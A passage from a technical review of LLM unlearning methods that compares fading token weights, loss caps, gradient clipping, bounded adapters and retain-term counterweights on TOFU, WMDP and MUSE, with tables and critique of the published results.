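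| Weight | Phi-1.5: retained | Phi-1.5: forgotten | Llama-2-7B: retained | Llama-2-7B: forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ascent) | 0.182 | 0.037 | 0.396 | 0.058 |
| Importance | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Combined | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

According to the paper's text, saturation retains notably more and importance forgets more completely, but in its results table importance retains more on both models and saturation forgets more. The plain-ascent row, which comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, suggests that the saturation weight didn't improve retention. On Llama, its result is almost the same as plain ascent's. That isn't surprising for $\tau=1$, because the weight only falls from 0.47 to 0.33 as a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the AdamW optimiser largely cancels a factor that changes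 so little.

Labelling tokens by hand is not practical for real unlearning requests, so Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute. They ranked the tokens in each answer by probability throughout training and found that the important ones tended to be less likely. A name, for example, is harder to predict than the grammar around it. Their simplified importance weight is therefore $(1-p)^\beta$, which gives unlikely tokens more weight. Their simplified saturation weight, $p^\beta$, is the same as WGA's and gives unlikely tokens less weight.

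The simplified importance weight has the wrong shape for a robust estimator. Its pull, $(1-p)^{\beta+1}$, keeps growing as $p$ falls and is largest when the token is completely forgotten, so it does not redescend. It also starts very slowly, since a memorised token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.00001 when $\beta=5$.

The measurements fit this. The table shows extraction strength for Llama-2-7B with a retain term at different values of $\beta$. Before unlearning, all the scores were between 0.85 and 0.86.

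| $\beta$ | $p^\beta$, 1%: retained | $p^\beta$, 1%: forgotten | $p^\beta$, 10%: retained | $(1-p)^\beta$, 1%: retained | $(1-p)^\beta$, 1%: forgotten | $(1-p)^\beta$, 10%: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

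With $\beta=0.01$, both weights are close to 1 for nearly every token and the results resemble plain gradient difference. As $\beta$ rises, the saturation weight preserves far more of the retained answers while still removing nearly all of the forget set. The importance weight with $\beta=5$ causes little forgetting on the small task, where training is short. On the 10 per cent task, training is long enough for it to erase the forget set completely, but it also ruins most of the retained answers. So the claim that saturation works better overall holds for these simplified weights, although the first experiment did not show it.

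Yang and colleagues also classify NPO and SimNPO as saturation methods because both gave larger weights to more likely answers throughout training. This corrects Wang and colleagues' earlier suggestion that NPO picks out key tokens.

They also tried a harder rule, which gives some tokens in each answer a weight of 1 and the rest 0. It beat equal weights but did worse than the smooth weights. Like the biweight, it can give tokens zero weight, but it selects a fixed share of the tokens regardless of how far the model has already forgotten them. When it selected the most likely tokens, the model first forgot the target data, then recovered some of the retained knowledge, and finally collapsed. Yang and colleagues recommend stopping in the second phase, which can be recognised by a stable loss.

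### What the size of the unit changes

Yang and colleagues then varied the unit that shares a saturation weight: a single token, a group of tokens with similar weights, a whole answer, or a whole training batch. They tried each unit with five values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.7. These are the results for Llama-2-7B on the 5 per cent task with $\beta = 0.7$.

| Unit | With retain term: retained | With retain term: forgotten | Without: retained | Without: forgotten |
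|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Answer | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Group of tokens | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a retain term, token weights did better on both measures. Without one, they completely destroyed the retained answers, while the coarser weights partly preserved them. We would expect this from the example with the name and the 35 ordinary words.

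Comparing answer weights with token weights at the same $\beta$ could be unfair. If an answer's weight uses the product of its token probabilities, as in NPO, it fades far faster than a token weight with the same exponent. But smaller exponents did not close the gap. With a retain term and $\beta=0.1$, answer weights forgot more than at larger $\beta$, leaving 0.07, but retained only 0.22, while token weights left nothing and retained 0.43.

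### SatImp

The combined method, SatImp, multiplies the two simplified weights:

$$v=p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}.$$

The weight is largest at $p=\beta_1/(\beta_1+\beta_2)$, which is 0.83 for the paper's setting of $\beta_1=5$ and $\beta_2=1$. It fades as a token is forgotten, as WGA's weight does, but unlike WGA's it also shrinks for tokens that the model predicts with near certainty. At a probability of 0.99 it is about a seventh of its maximum, which should spare some of the ordinary words. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* uses $\beta_1=4$ and $\beta_2=0.1$ on TOFU, which moves the peak to 0.98 and makes SatImp almost a pure saturation weight.

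Yang and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU with a retain term. The table shows the 10 per cent task with Llama-2-7B.

| Method | Retained | Forgotten | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.853 | 0.861 | 0.635 | $5\times10^{-18}$ |
| Gradient difference | 0.210 | 0.000 | 0.520 | $3\times10^{-30}$ |
| NPO | 0.642 | 0.095 | 0.614 | 0.016 |
| SimNPO | 0.601 | 0.170 | 0.607 | $5\times10^{-6}$ |
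| WGA | 0.647 | 0.003 | 0.630 | $5\times10^{-17}$ |
| SatImp | 0.667 | 0.015 | 0.632 | $3\times10^{-18}$ |

SatImp retained the most, but its lead over WGA is small and may be due to tuning. WGA's scores in this comparison match those for $\beta=1$ in the experiment that varied $\beta$. With $\beta=2$, WGA retained 0.673 and left 0.002 on the same task, both better than SatImp's results.

The forget quality of WGA and SatImp is as poor as that of the original model. They have forgotten nearly everything as measured by extraction strength, so they must be far from the retrained reference in the opposite direction from the original model. Yang and colleagues set forget quality aside because, in their view, it doesn't suit the goal of removal. If a developer needs the model to look as if it had never seen the data, NPO comes closest in this table.

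All of these results depend on the retain term. When Yang and colleagues dropped it, WGA and SatImp still collapsed on the 5 and 10 per cent tasks, with a model utility of zero on both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. NPO, with its whole-answer weight, did better but still poorly, with a utility on Llama of 0.39 on the 5 per cent task and 0.28 on the 10 per cent task. A fading weight slows the movement caused by each example, but at these sizes it did not slow it enough to preserve the model's utility.

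On WMDP, Yang and colleagues kept the settings from TOFU and added a retain term. SatImp, WGA, NPO and SimNPO all lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65 to about 26 per cent, roughly the level of guessing. But SatImp kept 53.9 per cent on MMLU, compared with 48.1 for WGA and about 44 for NPO and SimNPO. The original model scored 58.5. On MUSE's books, SimNPO scored higher on retained knowledge (45.1) than SatImp (37.9) or WGA (36.7), but it also left much more of the books' content in the model.

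### Comparisons by other teams

Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so independent comparisons of the weights are useful. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built a common software framework and gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials on TOFU. They ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of their forgetting, utility and privacy scores. The privacy score compares how well an attacker can detect the forgotten data in the unlearned model and in the retrained reference.

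| Model | Forgetting | Utility | Privacy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranked first because it forgot about as much as the retrained reference model. NPO forgot more than that and kept nearly all its utility, but its privacy score of 0.06 lowered its harmonic mean. The tuning may partly explain that score. Because a developer cannot compute the privacy score without a retrained reference, Dorna and colleagues chose the settings by forgetting and utility alone, which favors forgetting too much. They also warn that combining the scores another way produces a very different ranking.

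The same study also tested twelve unlearning measures on models that the team trained with or without the forgotten facts. Extraction strength was the most reliable, which gives some support to Wang's and Yang's teams' preference for it. The truth ratio behind TOFU's forget quality best distinguished the two kinds of model, but it was less reliable when the researchers retrained a model on the forgotten data.

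WGA and SatImp were not among the eight methods. Later versions of the framework include them, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) uses both as standard baselines on newer Llama and Qwen models.

Weights that use only probability do less well in a comparison in *Learning What to Forget* (2026), which tuned every method with the same two-stage search and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B. On TOFU's 10 per cent task, a method that learns its token weights scored 91.7 on the paper's overall measure, and RMU, which changes internal features instead of raising the loss, scored 85.9. Both scored well above the preference-based methods, the family that includes NPO and SimNPO. The learned weights are the paper's own method, so their lead should be treated with caution, but that concern does not apply to RMU. Earlier work had placed RMU below several preference-based methods on TOFU, and *Learning What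 to Forget* attributes the change mostly to choosing the right layer. It describes published baselines as "unusually sensitive" to their settings.

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) accepts that WGA reduces the excessive forgetting caused by gradient ascent, but objects that the method specifies neither what exactly the model should forget nor how it should answer afterwards. Tuning would not fix this, because a fading weight controls only how long gradient ascent keeps lowering a token's probability. The remaining probability can end up on any other token in the vocabulary.

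## Caps, clipping and bounded parameters

Besides using a fading weight, a developer can limit the loss, the gradient, the optimiser's steps or the parameters, or add a second objective that opposes the ascent. These measures guard against two failures. One is a single step large enough to ruin the model, as in Huang and colleagues' attacks on image classifiers. The other is endless drift, in which ordinary steps in the same direction add up until the model collapses, as on TOFU.

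### Hard caps

The simplest limit replaces $\log p$, which ascent drives towards minus infinity, with $\max(\log p,-c)$. The derivative with respect to $\log p$ is 1 above $-c$ and 0 below it, so a forget example contributes its full gradient until $\log p$ reaches $-c$, and none after that. This stops the drift at a probability of about 1 in 22,000 when $c=10$.

Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *EvoMU*, found a loss of this kind by automated search. A small language model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, writes ten candidate losses as computer code, each with a suggested training length. The system trains a model with every candidate, scores the results for forgetting and utility, and feeds the best losses back for revision, until it has tried 65. One run on TOFU's 5 per cent task produced

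$$\max(z_F,-10)-0.4\,z_R+0.6\max(z_F-z_F^0,0),$$

where $z_F$ and $z_R$ are the average log-probabilities per token of a forget answer and a retain answer, and $z_F^0$ is the value under the original model. This objective can't fall below −10. But because the cap applies to the average, a few tokens in an answer can still become extremely improbable before it takes effect.

Another run produced a smooth version, $\log(e^{z_F}+10^{-6})$, which levels off near −13.8. Its derivative with respect to $z_F$ is the saturation weight $p/(p+\tau)$, where $p$ is the answer's average probability and $\tau=10^{-6}$.

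The caps probably made little difference, because the search did about as well without them. Over five runs, extraction strength on the forget set ended between 0.03 and 0.05, and model utility between 0.61 and 0.65. One loss was $z_F-\min(z_R,0.4)$. Its cap never applies because $z_R$ is a log-probability and so is never above zero, which makes the loss plain gradient difference.

The same is true of the main loss that Batorski and Swoboda report for the 5 per cent task:

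$$1.2\,(z_F-z_F^0)-(z_R-z_R^0).$$

They credit the original model's log-probabilities with keeping the model stable. But $z_F^0$ and $z_R^0$ do not depend on the weights being trained, so they vanish from the gradient, leaving gradient difference with $\lambda=1.2$. Their loss for WMDP is also gradient difference, with $\lambda=1.5$. It kept 53 per cent on MMLU, while their gradient-difference baseline kept 26 per cent at nearly the same accuracy on the biology questions. The gain must therefore come from the relative weight, the training length or other settings. When Batorski and Swoboda repeated the TOFU search with training fixed at ten epochs, the probability of retained answers fell from 0.95 to 0.83, so early stopping probably accounted for part of the benefit.

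A cap can also be placed at the wrong end of the loss. For the MUSE news articles, the search produced $0.35\min(z_F-z_R,1)$. Its gradient is zero when the forget answer is much more probable than the retain answer, which is when the most forgetting remains to be done. Below the cap, the loss is again gradient difference with no lower limit, so the cap prevents neither failure. After eight epochs, the model kept most of its retained knowledge (48.0, compared with 53.8 for the retrained reference), but it also had much more knowledge of the forgotten articles than the reference did.

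### Losses that level off

Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced the *unlikelihood loss*, $-\log(1-p)$, in 2019 to stop text generators from repeating themselves. Training minimizes it without a sign change, and it is never below zero. Its derivative with respect to the correct token's logit has size $p$, compared with $1-p$ for gradient ascent. It is therefore equivalent to gradient ascent with each token weighted by $p/(1-p)$, which is 9 for a token with probability 0.9, 1 at 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.01. With only two labels, it is ordinary cross-entropy on the opposite label, so the forget example has a positive weight again.

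The unlikelihood loss lowers the correct token without choosing what should replace it. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, designed the *inverted hinge loss* to make that choice:

$$\ell=1+p_y-p_j,$$

where $y$ is the correct token and $j$ is the most probable wrong one. The loss lies between 0 and 2. Its derivatives with respect to the logits are

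$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_y}=p_y(1-p_y+p_j),\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_j}=-p_j(1+p_y-p_j),$$

and $p_v(p_j-p_y)$ for every other token $v$. (The published formula for the last case contains a stray −1.) The table compares the resulting push on the logits with that of gradient ascent, for a token that the model still remembers and for one it has nearly forgotten.

| Probabilities (correct, runner-up, all others) | Method | Correct | Runner-up | All others |
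|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | Gradient ascent | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | Inverted hinge | −0.14 | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| 0.01, 0.60, 0.39 | Gradient ascent | −0.99 | +0.60 | +0.39 |
| 0.01, 0.60, 0.39 | Inverted hinge | −0.02 | +0.25 | −0.23 |

Once the model gives the correct token a probability near zero, the inverted hinge loss hardly lowers that probability further. Almost all the remaining gradient raises the probability of the most likely alternative token. This is close to training on a replacement answer, which *WAGLE* (2024) also describes as giving a bounded forget loss.

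None of the smooth losses stops the drift completely. The next table uses the single-logit model again, with the logit starting at 2.2 (a probability of 0.9) and steps of size 0.5. With two labels, the inverted hinge reduces to $2p$.

| Method | Logit after 25 steps | 50 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | −1.1 | −13.2 | −38.2 | −488.2 |
| Gradient capped at 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.3 | −2.8 | −47.8 |
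| Hard cap, $c=10$ | −1.1 | −10.2 | −10.2 | −10.2 |
| Inverted hinge | −2.0 | −3.4 | −4.4 | −6.9 |
| Unlikelihood | −2.2 | −3.0 | −3.8 | −6.2 |

The smooth losses cause faster forgetting than ascent at first, but the forgetting then slows to a logarithmic rate. The hard cap stops it, but far below any plausible level for a retrained model. Choosing a better $c$ would again require the missing target. All of these losses limit only the error, so an example with high leverage can still cause one very large step.

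Garg and colleagues collected results for the inverted hinge, mostly from Cha and colleagues. With the small model GPT-Neo-125M on TDEC, plain ascent and the inverted hinge both ran for about 17 epochs and left almost no extractable text. Perplexity rose from 17.8 to 577.8 under ascent, but only to 18.1 under the inverted hinge.

On TOFU, the inverted hinge loss protected utility more reliably than it produced forgetting. Cha and colleagues speed up forgetting by starting their LoRA adapters from the weights that matter most to the forget set. With these adapters, gradient difference reduced utility to zero on the 10 per cent task for both Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. Using the inverted hinge as the forget loss kept utility at 0.51 for Phi and 0.63 for Llama, nearly the original levels. Forget quality was 0.30 on Llama, well above the usual threshold of 0.05, but only about $10^{-12}$ on Phi.

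### Label smoothing over examples

Ordinary label smoothing moves some of the target probability from the correct label to the others. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, apply the idea to whole examples. They pair each forget example with $K-1$ "normal" ones, which on TOFU are similar questions from the retain set or, failing that, answers such as "I don't know". With a smoothing rate $r$, the weights on the losses are

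$$-\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,r\Big)\ \text{for the forget example},\qquad -\frac{r}{K}\ \text{for each normal example}.$$

With $K=4$ and $r=-0.8$, the forget example has a weight of −1.6 and each normal example 0.2. A positive $r$ would mean ascent on the normal examples too. (One of the paper's equations has the opposite sign, but positive rates lowered scores on retained answers for two of the three models, which fits the signs given here.)

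The weights always add up to −1, so descent on the normal examples never outweighs ascent on the forget example, and the forget loss is still unbounded cross-entropy. So despite its name, the method is gradient difference with a well-chosen retain set, and it doesn't guarantee protection against either failure.

Pang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about collapse, because they used the 1 per cent task with settings under which plain ascent did not collapse either. On Llama-2-7B, ascent had a forget quality of 0.007 and a utility of 0.599. With $r=-0.4$, forget quality was the same and utility was 0.603. The clearest gain was on OPT-2.7B, where forget quality rose from 0.05 to 0.40 at $r=-4$ while utility fell from 0.485 to 0.475.

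### Clipping the gradient

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a threshold to that length. Most training software clips the average gradient of a batch. Clipping each example's gradient before averaging takes more memory or time, but it limits how much any one example can contribute to the average, which clipping the average does not.

Suppose a batch has four forget examples. Three have gradients of length 1 in the same direction, and the fourth has a gradient of length 100 at right angles to the others. With a threshold of 1, the examples contribute to the step as follows.

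| Source | No clipping | Batch clipped | Each example clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ordinary examples | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Extreme example | 25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Clipping the batch gradient and clipping each example's gradient both prevent the enormous step. But batch clipping keeps the step's direction, so the extreme example still controls it and the other three hardly affect it. Clipping each example's gradient bounds every example's influence on the step, including that of examples with high leverage.

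Batch clipping can also weaken a retain term. Yang and colleagues warn that extreme gradients from ascent can dominate those of the retain loss. If the forget gradient has length 100 and the retain gradient has length 1, clipping their sum to length 1 shrinks the retain part to about 0.01. Clipping the two gradients separately would avoid this.

Neither kind of clipping stops drift, because a clipped pull is bounded but does not fade. *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a linear classifier trained on one example at a time, clipping is equivalent to changing the loss so that it becomes linear beyond a threshold, much like Huber's. A mislabelled example then keeps pulling at constant strength, however badly it fits. The paper also proves that, on some perfectly separable datasets, random label flips make the best classifier under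 such a loss no better than guessing. In a simulation with one parameter, 50 outliers among 10,000 good points moved the parameter's best value from infinity to zero, the same shrinkage that Croux and colleagues proved for logistic regression.

Their remedy is to clip only one factor of the gradient. The derivative of $-\log p$ with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$, and they limit its size to $\tau>1$. This gives the loss

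$$\ell_\tau=\begin{cases}-\log p & \text{if } p>1/\tau,\\ 1+\log\tau-\tau p & \text{if } p\le1/\tau.\end{cases}$$

*Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) draws the same distinction: clipping on the parameters or logits lets outliers keep their influence, while clipping on the probabilities makes the loss nearly flat for them. The difference is large in practice. These are test accuracies on CIFAR-10 from Menon and colleagues, in per cent:

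| Labels flipped | Cross-entropy | With batch clipping | Generalised cross-entropy | $\ell_\tau$, $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.4 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 91.6 |
| 20% | 72.4 | 68.7 | 88.4 | 88.6 |
| 40% | 61.4 | 56.7 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| 60% | 40.6 | 44.2 | 60.0 | 72.2 |

Clipping helped only at the highest noise level. The worst-case theorem covers linear models and single-example steps, and Menon and colleagues expect results on real data to be better than the worst case. But these networks were trained in batches and still did badly.

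The generalised cross-entropy in the table is the loss behind WGA, so the comparison also applies to unlearning, at least by analogy. Ascent on $\ell_\tau$ would give each token a weight of $\min(1,\tau p)$. With $\tau=10$, a token would keep its full weight until its probability fell to 0.1, and the weight would then shrink in proportion to $p$. The loss on each token could not exceed 3.3.

*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) rescales the logit vector when its norm exceeds a threshold. In unlearning, this would give every token a minimum probability, provided the developer kept the clipping in the deployed model. According to the paper, bounding the features of intermediate layers is not enough, because the last layer can multiply them by any amount.

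### What the optimiser does to the weights

*SOUL* (2024) calls the choice of optimiser an overlooked factor in unlearning. It matters a great deal when weighting examples, because Adam and its variant AdamW divide by the size of recent gradients, which cancels almost any constant factor on the whole loss. Shrinking every forget weight equally therefore changes very little when there is no retain term. The factor of 0.35 in front of the news loss from the automated search also changes very little if training uses Adam.

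With a retain term, smaller forget weights help, but only in parameters that both losses affect. For example, suppose one parameter has a forget push of 2 and a retain push of −1, and another has a forget push of 1 and no retain push. Adam's steps under steady gradients all have about the same length, so only the sign of the total push matters. With a forget weight of 1, both parameters move in the forget direction. With a weight of 0.1, the first parameter's total is −0.8, so it reverses direction, while the second's is 0.1, so it still moves as far as before.

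Under Adam, a weight that falls during a short unlearning run can slow it, but a weight that stays nearly constant cannot, even if it is small. Adam divides each step by a running average of gradient size, so a constant weight cancels out. At the usual settings, this average covers roughly the last thousand steps, and many unlearning runs have fewer than a hundred, so large early gradients keep the later steps small. For example, if the gradient has size 1 for 30 steps and 0.01 for the next 30, Adam's step ends at about 7 per cent of its original length and is still shrinking.

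The evidence from real unlearning runs is indirect. Without a retain term, the saturation weight with $\tau=1$ did almost exactly as well as plain ascent on Llama. A clean test would compare constant and fading weights under both Adam and ordinary gradient descent.

### Bounded adapters

Garg and colleagues keep the unbounded loss but bound the parameters. In the feedforward layers, they replace the LoRA adapter's matrix product, $AB^\top$, with $\sin(\omega AB^\top)$ or $\tanh(AB^\top)$, applied entry by entry. The adapter then cannot change any entry of the frozen matrix by more than 1, regardless of the size or number of training steps.

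In principle this limits both failures, but only loosely. A feedforward matrix in Llama-2-7B has about 45 million entries, most of them no larger than a few hundredths in a trained model, so changing each by up to 1 would completely overwrite the original matrix. The bound also does not cover the attention layers, where gradients under ordinary LoRA methods grew from 15 to 850 during unlearning and the sine adapters made little difference.

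Garg and colleagues compared several functions on TOFU's 10 per cent task with Phi-1.5 and gradient difference. The retrained reference has a utility of 0.52.

| Function applied to $AB^\top$ | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary LoRA) | $10^{-15}$ | 0.28 |
| ReLU (unbounded) | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.02 |
| Clipping to ±1.5 | 0.018 | 0.35 |
| Sigmoid | 0.025 | 0.47 |
| Tanh | 0.024 | 0.48 |
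| Sine, $\omega=100$ | 0.943 | 0.52 |

All the bounded versions kept more utility than the unbounded ones, which supports the theory. But only the sine passed the threshold for forget quality, so boundedness can't be the whole explanation. Garg and colleagues point out that the sine turns a low-rank matrix into a high-rank one, which gives the adapter more freedom. Their test of different frequencies fits this explanation. The sine has the same bound at every $\omega$, and utility stayed the same from $\omega=1$ to 300, but forget quality rose until about $\omega=100$.

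With the sine adapters, the choice of forget loss hardly mattered. Over five runs, forget quality averaged 0.72 with gradient difference and 0.73 with the inverted hinge, so bounding the parameters seems to make it unnecessary to bound the loss as well.

The forget-quality figures may not be reliable. The sine scores 0.94 in the main comparison but 0.72 in the five-run average, and the tanh scores 0.34 in one table but 0.024 in another. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the values are 0.85 to 0.92 in the text but 0.42 to 0.48 in the table. More seriously, the average truth ratio on the forget set is 0.48 with the sine, the same as before unlearning, while the retrained reference model has 0.63. Forget quality compares the distributions of this ratio in the unlearned and retrained models, so it is hard to see how the sine model could score 0.94.

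On the MUSE news articles, the retained-knowledge score fell from 55.2 to 42.1 with sine adapters and to 31.4 with tanh adapters. The score for knowledge of the forgotten articles fell to 5.2 with sine adapters, far below the retrained reference's 33.1, so the bound did not prevent unlearning from overshooting.

### Counterweights and when they fail

Most unlearning methods rely on a second objective to limit how much the model changes. Besides the ordinary retain loss, a common choice is a *KL penalty*, which penalises departures from the original model's predictions. The next table shows model utility for Phi-1.5 on TOFU's 5 per cent task, from a starting value of 0.52. Garg and colleagues label these runs as full fine-tuning, but the results change with the rank of the LoRA adapters (the width of their small matrices), so the runs probably used adapters.

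| Method | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ascent | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Inverted hinge | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The KL penalty made almost no difference. Its gradient on the logits is $p-p^0$, the current probabilities minus the original ones. This gradient is zero at the start and its length never exceeds a fixed bound, so a push that does not fade can overcome the penalty.

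An example with a single logit shows this. Suppose a forget example and a retain example depend on the same logit, with an original probability of 0.9 and a current probability of $p$. Ascent pushes the logit down with force $\lambda(1-p)$, and a KL penalty with weight 1 pushes it up with force $0.9-p$. The table shows where the two forces balance, and where they would balance if the ascent force were multiplied by a weight of $p$, which fades as the probability falls.

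| Forget weight $\lambda$ | Plain ascent: final $p$ | Weighted by $p$: final $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | no balance | 0.68 |
| 2 | no balance | 0.41 |

For plain ascent, the balance disappears at $\lambda=0.9$, and the logit then falls without limit. With the fading weight, a balance always exists, because the downward push vanishes near $p=0$, where the penalty is strongest. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found the KL penalty more protective than the ordinary retain loss when they combined it with NPO, even though it failed here with plain ascent.

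A counterweight can also fade when the model needs it most. The loss that Batorski and Swoboda report for TOFU's 10 per cent task is

$$e^{z_F-z_F^0}-0.6\,e^{z_R-z_R^0}.$$

The first term fades as the model forgets, as it should, but the second also fades as a retained answer becomes less likely. If the answer's average token probability drops to a hundredth of its original value, the pull that should restore it drops from 0.6 to 0.006. The loss used for the Harry Potter books instead raises the retain weight from 1 to 1.3 whenever a retained answer becomes less likely than it was originally. With that loss, the score for retained knowledge was 53.6, compared with 0.1 for gradient difference and 67.0 before unlearning.

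An explicit constraint on the retain loss goes further. The developer sets a ceiling, and the algorithm raises the retain weight as far as necessary to keep the loss below it. If the algorithm enforces the ceiling after every step, the forget-set gradient cannot drive the retain loss above it, however large that gradient is. But like any retain term, the constraint does not limit parameter changes that leave the model's behavior on the measured retain examples unchanged, however low the ceiling.

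## The price of fading weights: incomplete forgetting

Robust estimates are less precise than the mean when the data contain no outliers. Statisticians measure this loss by an estimate's *efficiency*, which is the variance of the best available estimate divided by its own variance. The mean is the best estimate of the centre of normally distributed data. The median's efficiency is $2/\pi$, or 64 per cent, so it needs about 157 measurements to be as precise as the mean of 100 measurements. By standard textbook figures, Huber's estimate with a threshold of 1.345 standard deviations and the biweight with a cut-off of 4.685 are both 95 per cent efficient. Lowering the biweight's cut-off to 3.14 guards against closer outliers but reduces its efficiency to 80 per cent, because more of the good measurements lose weight.

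In unlearning, the examples that become extreme are the ones the developer wants to remove, so a weight that fades for extreme examples reduces forgetting, whereas in robust statistics it reduces precision. This comparison is an inference from the definitions. In the single-logit model, plain ascent lowers the probability $p$ from 0.9 to 0.001 in 38 steps. Multiplying each step by $p$ increases this to about 2,000 steps, and multiplying by $p^5$ increases it to about $4\times10^{14}$.

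The analogy is imperfect because a statistician can make up for lost efficiency by collecting more data, but a larger forget set does not help a model that stops too early. Another difference is that a weight of zero removes an outlier's influence in the biweight but only ends the ascent in unlearning. The model then stays where it is unless the retain term moves it.

### When a faded weight costs nothing

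In simple models, the retain term does complete the forgetting. In the earlier example with ten numbers, once the forget weight has faded to zero, descent on the retain numbers leads to the retrained answer from any starting point. But in a large network, the retain loss is usually close to its minimum before unlearning starts, so further training on it changes the model little.

In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026) derive a general formula for the difference between the predictions of gradient difference and those of the retrained model in ridge regression. (This Zhao is not the Zhao of RapidUn.) The difference shrinks to zero as the weight on the forget loss does, so fading weights reduce the error in this setting.

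Zhao and colleagues also made a small classifier forget one of the ten handwritten digits. Gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO ended with nearly the same forget loss, about 4.4, and none of the resulting models ever recognised the digit. But on the forgotten images, their logits differed from the retrained model's by 0.038 for gradient difference, 0.032 for NPO and only 0.009 for SimNPO. SimNPO's example weights had faded to about 0.0001, which nearly switched off its forget term. When they swapped the $\beta$ settings of NPO and SimNPO, each method behaved as the other had before.

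This is evidence that a faded weight can keep a model close to the reference, but weaker evidence that it can move a model there. This is because a run that starts from the original model can reach a different solution, for which the formula fails.

### Where fourteen methods stop

In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues tested how completely fourteen existing methods make language models forget, using TOFU's 10 per cent task and Llama models of three sizes. Their measure is again the margin $m$, the log-probability of the correct token minus that of the most likely wrong one, at the position in each answer where the model is least certain. An average over all positions would mostly reflect easy words, which even the retrained reference predicts with confidence. The *cliff gap* is the unlearned model's average margin minus the reference's. If it is positive, the unlearned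 model still favours the correct token more than the reference does.

The table shows the average margins for seven of the methods. PDU treats the retain loss as a constraint. UNDIAL trains the model towards its original predictions with the correct token's logit lowered, and JensUn trains it towards predictions that give the correct token almost no probability.

| Model | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
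|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| Gradient difference | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| RMU | −1.22 | −1.66 | −3.62 |
| PDU | −1.12 | −0.56 | −0.10 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| JensUn | −0.56 | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| UNDIAL | −0.14 | +0.21 | +0.47 |

At one billion parameters, the reference typically gives the strongest wrong token about 55 times the probability of the right one. The ratio is about 8 for NPO and less than 2 for SimNPO. Of the 42 combinations of method and size, 41 did not reach the reference. The exception was the eight-billion-parameter model trained with gradient difference, which had lost its general abilities.

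SimNPO, whose weight fades early, stopped well above NPO, whose weight fades late. We would expect this if fading weights cause incomplete forgetting. But gradient difference, whose forget weight does not fade, also forgot incompletely at the two smaller sizes, so fading can't be the only cause.

The count of 41 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because eight of the fourteen methods are NPO or variants of it, and a few had barely forgotten anything. One NPO variant still had 0.89 and JensUn had 0.71 on an average of four forgetting scores, where 1 means perfect recall. Stronger settings might have made them forget more. On the MUSE news articles, eleven of thirteen methods ended within 1.1 of the reference's margin. Yin and colleagues conclude that the margin distinguishes models less well on long news passages, but the result may equally mean that these methods forgot enough of the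 articles.

### The argument for a floor

Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with a four-step argument about *stationary points*, where the gradients of the forget and retain losses cancel and the model's parameters stop changing.

1. **The push fades.** For some losses, the push on the correct token's logit goes to zero as its probability does. For NPO it is at most $2(p/p^0)^\beta$, where $p^0$ is the token's original probability, provided that no token in the answer has become more likely than it was.
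2. **The retain term pulls back.** The forget and retain sets share words and sentence patterns. On TOFU, 44 per cent of the distinct pairs of adjacent words in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Lowering a forget token's logit therefore tends to raise the retain loss too, and the retain term resists.
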